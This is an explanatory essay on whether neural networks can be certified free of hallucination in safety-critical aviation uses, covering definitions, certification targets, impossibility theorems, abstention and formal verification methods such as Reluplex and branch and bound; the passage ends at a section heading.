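# Can a neural network be certified free of hallucination in safety-critical decisions, and which guarantees are available?

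## What it would mean to certify a network free of hallucination

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Neural networks sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce outputs that nothing available to them supports, such as an obstacle on an empty runway or a repair step that no manual contains. A decision is safety-critical if an error in it can lead to death, serious injury or major damage. When a network's output informs such a decision, the operator would like an assurance that hallucinations cannot happen. Regulated industries usually give assurances through certification, a formal finding by an authority or accredited body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use.

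Whether a network can receive that finding depends heavily on how the requirement is worded. Loosely used, "free of hallucination" could refer to several promises of very different strength. Two examples from aviation, which states its safety targets in numbers, help to distinguish them.

One is a vision network on an airliner. A camera films the runway during the approach, and the network marks any aircraft, vehicle or other obstacle on it and warns the pilots. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, includes visual landing and the detection of runway incursions among the concrete uses of AI in aviation. (EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the EU's aviation regulator.)

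The other is an assistant for maintenance engineers, built on a large language model, which is a network trained to continue text. The Lufthansa Group presented its investigation of such an assistant for troubleshooting at EASA's AI Days in Cologne in August 2025. EASA (2025) describes the work as part of an Innovation Partnership Contract, under which companies explore real applications with the regulator. EASA's summary gives no results, so the study serves here only as a realistic setting, not as evidence about error rates.

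The software company Nagarro describes how it built such an assistant for a large German airline. This may or may not be the system in the Lufthansa study. The software cuts the technical manuals into passages and stores each one as a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When an engineer describes a fault, the software finds the passages closest to that description and gives them to the language model, which writes the answer. Nagarro calls the answers "grounded entirely in verified official sources". The model does receive official text, but retrieval alone does not prevent it from adding a step that isn't in the manuals.

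### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) reports that researchers first used "hallucination" for text that was not grounded in the model's input, and later for fluent text that is wrong about the world. Surveys now tend to keep both meanings. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for content that goes beyond the prompt or the retrieved documents, and "factuality hallucination" for content that contradicts world knowledge or that nobody can verify.

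The older meaning is more workable for certification because an assessor can compare an answer with the documents the system had, while nobody has a complete list of what is true. Under this meaning, a hallucination is an output presented as fact that neither the system's input nor its reference sources support. Let *x* be the input, *R* the reference sources, *y* the output and *C(y)* the set of claims that *y* presents as fact. The output contains a hallucination if *x* and *R* together do not support some claim *c* in *C(y)*. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as support. A competent engineer can usually judge whether a passage in a manual supports a repair step. An image supports the claim that an object is present if it shows the object.

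Under this definition, a correct answer can still be a hallucination if it lacks support. If the assistant guesses a tightening torque, it has hallucinated even if the guess is right. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also counts some factually correct outputs as hallucinations, but because the model's reasoning failed. A wrong answer, meanwhile, may not be a hallucination. If the assistant copies a misprint from the manual, it has not hallucinated, because it followed its source, though the aircraft is no safer for that. Similarly, the vision network does not hallucinate when it reports a truck shown in a frozen camera frame, even if the truck left the runway a minute ago.

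The definition must also separate hallucination from ordinary error. *HalluScore* (2026), a test set for language models, reserves "hallucination" for an unsupported real-world fact and labels every other incorrect output an "error". A wrong answer that expresses doubt counts as an error, since the model has not presented it as fact. This rule is sensible for labelling answers, but as a certification requirement it would mean a supplier could lower the hallucination rate by adding "possibly" to every answer, even if engineers still acted on the answers. The definition above has the same loophole because it includes the words "presented as fact". A certification requirement would have to close it, perhaps by treating every hedged answer as a refusal that the engineer may not act on.

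The definition is easier to apply to the vision network. A typical detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1, and the system reports the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold. A reported box that contains no object is a hallucination, which engineers usually call a "false positive". An object without a box is a missed detection, and a box around a real vehicle but a few metres out of place is an ordinary measurement error. Raising the threshold removes hallucinations but adds misses. A detector that never reports anything is free of hallucination, as is an assistant that refuses every question, so a requirement about hallucination is of little use without another about misses or refusals.

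In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars running a test version of its driver-assistance software because unsupported network outputs had caused false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. In its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla traced the problem to a communication fault between two onboard chips. The fault made the vision networks run irregularly and report velocities that the surrounding vehicles did not have. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. By Tesla's account, the fault lay in the computing around the networks and not in their training, so a certificate covering only the trained network would probably have missed it.

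The other case concerns medical records. Koenecke, Choi, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's speech-transcription network Whisper and found that about 1% of transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences absent from the audio. They judged 38% of these inventions harmful in content, for example because the invented text added violence to what the speaker said. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a transcription tool built on Whisper, and that the tool erased the original recordings. A doctor who doubts a line in the transcript therefore can't check it against the audio.

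### How a trained network turns an input into an output

A network's input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a code for each fragment of a word. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Layer *k* computes *h*ₖ₊₁ = σ(*W*ₖ*h*ₖ + *b*ₖ), where *W*ₖ and *b*ₖ hold the weights and constants and σ is the simple function. The last layer of a detector yields boxes and scores. The last layer of a language model yields a probability for every possible next word fragment. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps, each of which reduces the measured error on a batch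 of examples.

The code that does all this is short, generic arithmetic, and the same code with other weights would sort photographs of cats. No line in it specifies that the network should report an obstacle only where there is one, and a reviewer who reads the weights finds millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Basic language-model training does not contain such a rule either. It rewards likely text, and an invented repair step with a plausible part number can be very likely.

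### What certification normally certifies

Conventional safety-critical software starts from a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Engineers break it into smaller requirements and write code for each, and a reviewer can trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, acknowledges that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully in this way. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Chambers, 2025) reproduces a message in which Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist, says that nobody he knows among those revising IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, sees how a deep network could satisfy the standard's software part.

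A certificate also specifies an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is approved to work. For the vision network, these might be daylight approaches to paved runways in visibility above some minimum. For the assistant, the domain might be questions about listed aircraft types whose current manuals are in its library. The certificate also sets a failure-rate target, the highest permitted frequency of a given failure. A performance figure means little without all of these. Nagarro's page, for instance, prints "80%" beside "answer reliability" without defining what the figure measures.

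In aviation, the target depends on how severe the failure would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, distinguishes five severity classes. The table gives the targets in common use and the design assurance level, which is the grade of rigour developers must apply to the function or component.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Usual target, average per flight hour | Design assurance level |
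|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a large loss of safety margin | Below 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, heavier crew workload, possible injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Below 1 in 1,000 (a European reference value) | D |
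| No safety effect | None | None | E |

Under EASA's guidance, as the training company Sassofia (2024) restates it, a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur during the combined operational life of all aircraft of the type, while a hazardous failure may occur a few times over that combined life.

The figure of one in a billion comes from accident statistics and a rough division. JAR-25's *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, put the historical rate of serious accidents at about one per million flight hours. Regulators attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

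These rates suit hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. A software mistake is present from the start and appears whenever an input triggers it, so aviation practice assigns software no failure probability and relies on the design assurance level instead. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. A trained network doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its weights are fixed, like other software, but its mistakes are scattered over so many different inputs that in service they seem to occur at random, as hardware failures do.

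Severity depends on what the aircraft and crew do with an output. A phantom obstacle that only triggers a warning will usually make the pilots abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre they train for, and a safety analyst might classify that as minor or major. If the same phantom made the aircraft swerve automatically close to the ground, the severity could be much worse. Failing to detect an airliner on the runway could be catastrophic. An invented repair step might belong to any severity class, depending on the part and on who inspects the work.

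Even the milder targets are demanding. A camera system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If a single false detection were enough to cause a major failure, a target of one major failure per 100,000 hours would allow one false detection in 3.6 billion images. Designers can ease this requirement by sounding the alarm only when an obstacle appears in several consecutive images, but these images look alike and tend to produce the same mistake.

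### Four forms a guarantee can take

In plain English, "free of hallucination" means that the network never hallucinates on any input in its operational design domain, which is the strongest guarantee. Proving this would require a mathematical description of every admissible input and of which outputs each one supports. No formula separates all pictures of an empty runway from all pictures of an occupied one, and if one existed, there would be little need for a network. Proofs can cover narrower properties, for example that small changes in brightness to one particular picture never produce an obstacle report. For language models, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarises theorems that imply some hallucination is inevitable, though how far they apply to a narrow task is a separate question.

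Under a statistical guarantee, the probability that an output contains a hallucination is at most ε for inputs drawn from normal operation. "Free of hallucination" then allows hallucinations at a rate of up to ε, which could be one in a hundred or one in a billion. This rate is an average over a particular mix of cases. An assistant that invents a step in one answer per thousand overall might do so in one answer out of ten on a rare hydraulic fault, and a change in the fleet could make such faults common.

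If the system may abstain (decline to answer), the guarantee can be that the probability of a hallucination, given that the system answers, is at most ε. This suits the maintenance assistant well, since a refusal sends the engineer back to the manual, which takes some time. It suits the approach camera less well because pilots will take silence from an obstacle detector to mean that the runway is clear. The camera system therefore needs a separate "cannot tell" signal, and the crew needs a procedure for it. Any such guarantee should come with the share of cases in which the system answers.

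The remaining form of assurance covers how developers built the system and makes no direct claim about its outputs. It includes design assurance levels and learning assurance, the planned actions that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. In a commercial example, *High legal certainty when using AI in maintenance* (2024), Lufthansa Industry Solutions announced that its maintenance assistant had passed an inspection by the testing body TÜV SÜD and the software firm Calvin Risk against a framework for AI quality. The announcement mentions transparency, risk management and legal certainty but gives no rate of unsupported answers. Aviation's version is still being developed. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed AI rules. Werner (2026),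 in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives for defining a learned component's operational design domain but prescribes no tools or methods for meeting them.

On this basis, "free of hallucination" could mean only that competent people looked for the causes of hallucination in a disciplined way. This is a weaker claim than the phrase suggests, but aviation already trusts flight-control software largely on evidence about how engineers developed it. The difference is that those engineers can also show which requirement each line of code serves.

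## What the impossibility theorems prove and what they leave open

Several published theorems, from papers with words such as "inevitable" and "impossibility" in their titles, seem to rule out the strongest of these guarantees, "never on any input", for language models. Each theorem uses its own definition of hallucination and its own assumptions about the model, so how much it matters for an approach camera or a maintenance assistant depends on that definition and those assumptions.

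### A ground truth built to defeat the models

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure a computer can run that always finishes with an answer. It assumes a ground truth *f*, which assigns exactly one correct output *f(s)* to every input string *s*. The model trains on more and more correct input-output pairs. It hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of training, its output differs from *f(s)* on at least one input.

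The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with any list of models that a program can print one after another, counting each training stage of a model as a separate model. One such list can hold all models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and Xu and colleagues note that this includes every language model proposed so far. The proof also numbers the possible inputs, then defines *f* so that its answer differs from model 0's on input 0, from model 1's on input 1, and so on. The table shows the first four steps for yes-or-no answers.

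| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth *f* | no | no | yes | yes |

Every model on the list gets at least one input wrong, the one in bold. The function *f* is computable, since a program can run model *i* on input *i* and change the answer. To get infinitely many errors per model, Xu and colleagues make *f* disagree on input *i* with all the models from 0 to *i*. This is possible when answers are free text, because there is always a string that differs from all of those models' answers. Model *k* is then wrong on input *k* and on every later one. The theorem also covers any single computable model, since that is a list with one entry, although the ground truth then depends on the model.

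Every model therefore fails at some task, but this does not rule out a model that never fails at a given task, such as reporting whether a vehicle is on the runway. The proof assumes only that the model is computable, so it also applies to conventional software. Any flight-control program fails to compute some function, but regulators can still certify the program because the specification requires a different function. Xu and colleagues state their practical conclusion for models used as "general problem solvers".

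They also name specific tasks that present models cannot do. One is to list every string of length *n* over a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 50 there are about a quadrillion such strings, and a model whose running time grows only as a power of *n* must fail once *n* is large enough. A system can still avoid the resulting errors by refusing the task.

The definition is also about correctness rather than support, so it counts a faithfully copied misprint as a hallucination but not a lucky guess.

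### Infinitely many errors with negligible probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the result about infinitely many errors by constructing a single ground truth for which it holds for every computable model. No program can compute that ground truth, since such a program would itself be a model without errors. The paper then argues that the number of inputs on which a model errs is the wrong measure.

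They instead study the probability of a hallucination, Pr[*h(S)* ∉ *F*₀(*S*)], where *h* is the model, *S* is a question drawn at random from those users ask, and *F*₀(*S*) is the set of acceptable answers. An infinite set of questions can have a very small probability. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the thirtieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the probability that it answers a user's question wrongly is less than one in a billion.

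Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of a hallucination can fall below any chosen level, for any ground truth and any distribution of questions. Their proof uses a deliberately trivial program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in the training data. It returns the stored answer if a question is in the store and an empty string if not. If future questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, a large enough store will contain nearly all of them.

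For questions of up to 20 characters over an alphabet of 27 symbols, "large enough" means about 10³⁴ examples, the number the proof's formula gives for bringing the probability of hallucination below 1% with 99% confidence. A better program would not help much in the worst case, since Suzuki and colleagues also prove that the number of examples must grow exponentially unless we make assumptions about the structure of the questions. Real language is structured, and they do not suggest that practical systems need anything like this much data. Their result removes one argument that low hallucination rates are unachievable, but it doesn't show that any actual system has a low rate.

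Like other statistical guarantees, it also holds only on average over one mix of questions, and it lapses when the mix changes. Suzuki and colleagues point out that information theory routinely neglects errors of very small probability, but they grant that whether this is acceptable can depend on the field.

### Facts that appear only once in the training data

Diagonalisation does not establish how often a model will hallucinate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a rate for models that have only been through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The result applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster announces a 30% chance. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can infer from other facts, such as what a particular person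 ate for lunch last Tuesday. Even if the training text contains no falsehoods, a calibrated model will invent such facts at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this result by relating two tasks: producing valid text, and judging whether a given text is valid. Divide all plausible strings into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now set a test in which half the strings come from the training text, all of it valid, and half come at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test. It classifies a string as valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of strings in *E*. Let errᵢᵢᵥ be the share of the test it gets wrong (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid") and err the probability that it produces an error when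 generating text. Then

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings it classifies as valid and their total probability in the training text.

The inequality follows from adding up the two kinds of mistake on the test. If the model accepts an erroneous string, it gives that string a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the share of *E* that it wrongly accepts is at most the probability that it generates one of those strings. If it rejects valid strings, their total probability in the training text is within δ of the total probability the model gives to everything it rejects. The rejected strings include errors, whose probability counts towards err, and valid strings, which together contribute at most |*V*|/|*E*| because each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The share of *E* wrongly accepted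 and the training probability of the valid strings wrongly rejected add up to 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ, since each half of the test carries half the weight.

A model that can't tell valid strings from invalid ones will generate invalid ones, provided that it is well calibrated and that invalid strings far outnumber valid ones. Birthdays are an example, because they follow no pattern and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

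Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It matters because of an estimator due to Alan Turing: the share of items seen exactly once in a sample approximates the probability that the next item will be one not seen before. So about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people missing from the training data, and for them the model can only guess or decline. For *N* training examples, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%

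err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, here 364. With 100 million examples, the middle terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18% of birthday questions. With one million examples the last correction is much larger and the guaranteed floor drops to under 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight. At 100 million examples, an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

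Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on facts that appear repeatedly in its training data, or on systematic facts such as sums. They also exclude cases where the model is given a source text to work from, because software that could check answers against the source could also discard the bad ones.

The tightening torque of one bolt on one aircraft type may appear once in a general training corpus, or not at all, so the maintenance assistant answering from memory has much the same problem as with an obscure birthday. Once the assistant retrieves the right page of the manual, the singleton argument no longer gives a lower bound. The model may still misread the page or add to it, but no theorem of this kind implies that it must.

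### Models that may say "I don't know"

A model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question makes no errors, which is consistent with the inequality because the model is badly calibrated. If the training text always states a date, δ equals 1 and the lower bound becomes negative. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. Their example of a system that never hallucinates combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

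Later training can make a model less calibrated. Charts reproduced in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" show that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The paper also argues that developers usually reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model optimised for such scores should always guess.

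*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025), a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Its figures show how far this is from a guarantee. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Abstention removed a large share of the errors, but the newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered (26 out of every 48). Abstention helps only if the system declines in the right cases, and procedures that choose those cases with a statistical guarantee need further assumptions.

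There is also a theoretical limit on how much a system that never errs can answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines which questions a system that replies "yes", "no" or "abstain" can answer both correctly and definitely. For a formal theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, no program can say "yes" to every statement the theory proves, say "no" to every statement it refutes, and abstain on the rest. The statements to which it said "yes" would form a computable set containing every statement the theory proves and none that it refutes, and logicians showed decades ago that no such set exists. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes.

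Imamura adds that the obstacle disappears in decidable theories, where some algorithm can settle every question, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but not multiplication. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the tasks on which current models must fail, because the worst cases take far too long to compute. Both statements are correct, and a system can allow for both by abstaining when it reaches a time limit. Looking up a repair procedure in a finite library is neither undecidable nor too slow to compute.

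Other recent theorems concern the variety of what a model produces. They use a setting that Kleinberg and Mullainathan formalised in 2024 from Gold's work in the 1960s. An algorithm sees example strings from an unknown language in a known collection and must eventually generate valid strings of its own. Kalai and colleagues summarise the earlier results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its examples must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows errors to continue forever and limits only their long-run rate. It proves that for some collections no algorithm can hold that rate at any level below 100%. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds deadlines for producing strings and proves that, for some families of languages, capping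 the hallucination rate can force the lower limit of the share of strings delivered on time to zero.

Like the diagonalisation results, these are worst-case results about collections that mathematicians construct for the proofs. They also concern breadth, which a safety function often does not need. For example, an engineer needs one procedure that the manual supports, and the assistant need not produce every other acceptable wording.

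### Sampling and greedy decoding

A simpler argument for inevitability comes from how a language model generates text. The last layer computes a score *z*ᵢ for each possible next fragment, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). An exponential is always greater than zero, so every fragment has some chance of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its fragments' probabilities, so it is also greater than zero. A program that samples from the full distribution can therefore produce any string up to its maximum length, including an instruction to leave out a safety pin.

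Kalai and Vempala make this point in passing and add that hallucinations will be rare if their total probability is small. The argument rules out a hallucination rate of zero, but not a rate of one in a trillion.

Many systems don't sample from the full distribution. Some keep only the most likely fragments at each step and set the probability of the rest to zero. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely fragment, so the same prompt gives the same answer unless small numerical differences between computers change it. With either method, most strings have a probability of exactly zero, so the argument no longer applies.

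Greedy decoding can still produce errors, however. Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% evenly over the 365 dates. Sampling produces a date in 60% of attempts, nearly always a wrong one. If each answer is treated as a single choice, greedy decoding picks the most probable one, so it always answers "I don't know". But if one wrong date had a probability of 45%, greedy decoding would give that date every time, while sampling would give it in only 45% of attempts. For the maintenance assistant, greedy decoding would make an invented step easier to reproduce in testing, but every engineer who typed the same question would receive it.

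The vision network has no sampling step, so it computes the same bounding boxes whenever it receives the same image. It can still draw one around a vehicle that isn't there, because determinism doesn't guarantee correct output.

### Conflicting requirements inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the source of hallucination in how a model combines its internal components. The paper models inference as an auction in which these components, such as the attention heads that pass information between words, compete to influence the answer. Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, no way of combining the components can meet four requirements at once: the components truthfully report what they hold, the combined answer carries no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant component takes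 part, and the answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

These conditions are substantial. In the auction version, the components must compete over a fact that they all hold. In a version where the components report probabilities, they must assign different probabilities to the outcome that actually occurred, which creates the imbalance. For example, suppose two components give the correct next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model averages them to 0.5. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the model's penalty is 0.69 and the components' average penalty is 1.20, so the combination appears better informed than its parts by 0.51. If both components had given 0.5, there would be no gap.

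A third version concerns the transformer, the design behind most language models. In it, the gap is positive however an analyst divides the model into components. But Karpowicz acknowledges that the size of the gap changes with the division while the model's output stays the same. The size therefore cannot determine whether a repair step is in the manual. Karpowicz also states that the theorems do not prove any answer false, and that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer.

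The paper's example suggests how a safety function could operate despite the conflict. A user asks about the outcome of trade talks, and the model has information that the talks took place and what one side wanted, but not how they ended. It could invent a tariff cut of 15%, or it could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information on the result. Karpowicz counts the second reply as a sacrifice because users may find it unsatisfying, but for a maintenance engineer that drawback is minor.

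Karpowicz also proves that, under stated conditions, a program can decide whether an answer stays within a given body of evidence. That question depends only on the answer and the evidence, whereas nothing inside a model can guarantee in every case that its answer is true, because the facts that would settle the matter are not part of the model. This result favors defining hallucination as a lack of support from the evidence, though a supported answer can still be false.

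### Closed domains and the open world

In a finite, closed domain, a system can be completely free of hallucination. Suppose an aircraft's computers can issue 5,000 different fault codes and the manual gives one procedure for each. A 5,000-row table copied correctly from the manual returns the right procedure for every code, and inspectors can check every row. The airline would want a language model only because engineers also describe faults in their own words, and the model could match a description to the wrong code.

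Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects to the diagonal argument on the grounds that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length. There are therefore only finitely many of them, and in theory a training set could contain them all. In practice, there can be far too many to label. There are 256^1,000,000 possible black-and-white images with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels, a number with about 2.4 million digits, although nearly all of them are meaningless noise that a camera would never record.

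Bowen Xu nevertheless concludes that hallucination is inevitable, for a different reason. Xu distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts its training data, from false generalisation, where it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. Developers can correct false memorisation because the training data are finite, but false generalisation remains possible whenever the future may differ from the past. Xu's example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same hour every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered. A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know" to everything unfamiliar, but Xu rejects this, arguing that an intelligent machine should do more than a database.

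This is a philosophical argument about general intelligence, and it gives no error rate. The option it dismisses may be acceptable for a safety function. An airline might welcome an assistant that behaved like a database, and an approval can fix the assistant's library on a given date. The argument is stronger for the vision network, because new kinds of object can always appear on a runway. The network's operational design domain can exclude night and fog, but it can't exclude a new model of baggage tractor or an unfamiliar pattern of tyre marks.

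### What follows for a narrow safety function

Xu and colleagues call it a direct corollary of their theorems that, without external aids such as guardrails, a knowledge base or human control, language models cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision. This does not follow, because a safety-critical decision requires a system to learn a particular function, not every computable function. Taken literally, the same reasoning would bar every conventional autopilot. The diagonal proof doesn't support the advice, but the advice may still be good because a language model working from memory is exposed to the singleton problem. Xu and colleagues also note that their main theorem does not apply to a model that receives information about the ground truth from outside its training samples, as the maintenance assistant does when it retrieves a page.

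An assessor can use the theorems to reject some claims without testing. A supplier cannot truthfully promise that an assistant will answer every possible question correctly. It also cannot promise that a well-calibrated base model that answers every question from memory will make no errors on arbitrary facts missing from its training data. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how often users will ask about missing ones. A supplier who promises full coverage of a domain with no errors should have to show that the domain is finite or decidable, and that the system has time to compute the answers.

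Narrowing the assistant's function can avoid these obstacles. If the assistant displays only passages copied word for word from the current manual, it cannot display an invented step, whatever the language model computes. It can still choose the wrong passage and present it as the remedy for the fault the engineer is trying to fix, a claim the manual may not support. The remaining hallucination is a mistaken match between a fault and a procedure, which is easier to specify and count than unsupported free text.

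For the vision network, the unavoidable errors come from the images. If a dark vehicle and a patch of wet tarmac can produce the same pixels, a system that must answer "obstacle" or "clear" will sometimes be wrong, however good the network is. Allowing a "cannot tell" answer removes the forced error but leads to more abandoned landings. The theorems described here don't determine how often such images occur or how well a given network handles the rest. They are all compatible with a false-obstacle rate as high as one in a thousand images or as low as one in ten billion.

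## What formal verification proves about a trained network

The impossibility theorems concern whole classes of models and do not settle how any one network behaves. Formal verification is an attempt to prove a mathematical statement about all the outputs of a single trained network with fixed weights. Unlike a test, which covers only the images tried, a proof can cover infinitely many images, provided that someone can describe the set precisely.

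### The verification query

In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the verification problem with a precondition, which specifies a set *X* of inputs, and a postcondition, which specifies a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. Verifying a network *f* means proving that *f(x)* is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*.

A verifier is a program that checks such a property by searching for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. It proves that no counterexample exists, finds one, or stops without an answer, usually because it runs out of time. A sound method never reports a proof of a property that is false for the mathematical model it analyses. A complete method always reaches a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown" for a property that is true.

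A very small network can show how the methods work. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and its two hidden units are relu(*x*) and relu(−*x*), where relu(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output *y* is the sum of the hidden units, and the property to verify is that *y* is at most 1.5. A person can see that the network computes the absolute value of *x*, so *y* never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to establish this from the weights.

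### Constraint solving

Each hidden unit is either active (its input is positive and passes through unchanged) or inactive (its output is 0). Once we fix which units are active, the network becomes linear, and standard algorithms for linear constraints can check it. Two units give four cases. If only relu(*x*) is active, *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If only relu(−*x*) is active, *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. The remaining cases force *x* to be 0. No case reaches 1.5, so the property holds. But *n* units give 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

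*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids examining most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for solving linear constraints. The algorithm treats the input and output of each hidden unit as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent, and then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time.

They illustrate it with the same two-unit network, asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, and one hidden unit must then output 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, which forces the network's input *x* to be 0.5. The other unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as it should. All constraints now hold, so the algorithm has found such an input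 without considering any cases separately.

The verification algorithm splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that unit five times. On larger networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Passing ranges through the network instead of exact values takes less computation. In the example, *x* and −*x* both lie between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit outputs something between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, this bound neither proves nor disproves the property. The sum could reach 2 only if both units output 1 at once, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it treats the two units' inputs as independent.

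Splitting the input range at *x* = 0 fixes the problem. For *x* between 0 and 1, relu(*x*) lies between 0 and 1 and relu(−*x*) is exactly 0, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same range by symmetry. The property holds on both halves, which together cover every input, so the verifier has proved it. This procedure, called branch and bound, computes bounds and, wherever they are too loose to decide, divides the problem and tries again.

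Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. If the input *z* of a unit lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then relu(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). In the example, this gives relu(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and relu(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. These bounds sum to 1, which proves the property without any split. Linear bounds like these preserve some of the dependencies between units, but in deep networks they become looser from layer to layer.

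A verifier can divide the input ranges of a network with a few inputs, but halving each pixel's range once in a million-pixel picture would produce 2^1,000,000 pieces. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually branch on hidden units, treating a unit as active in one branch and inactive in the other.

### Why no method is fast on every network

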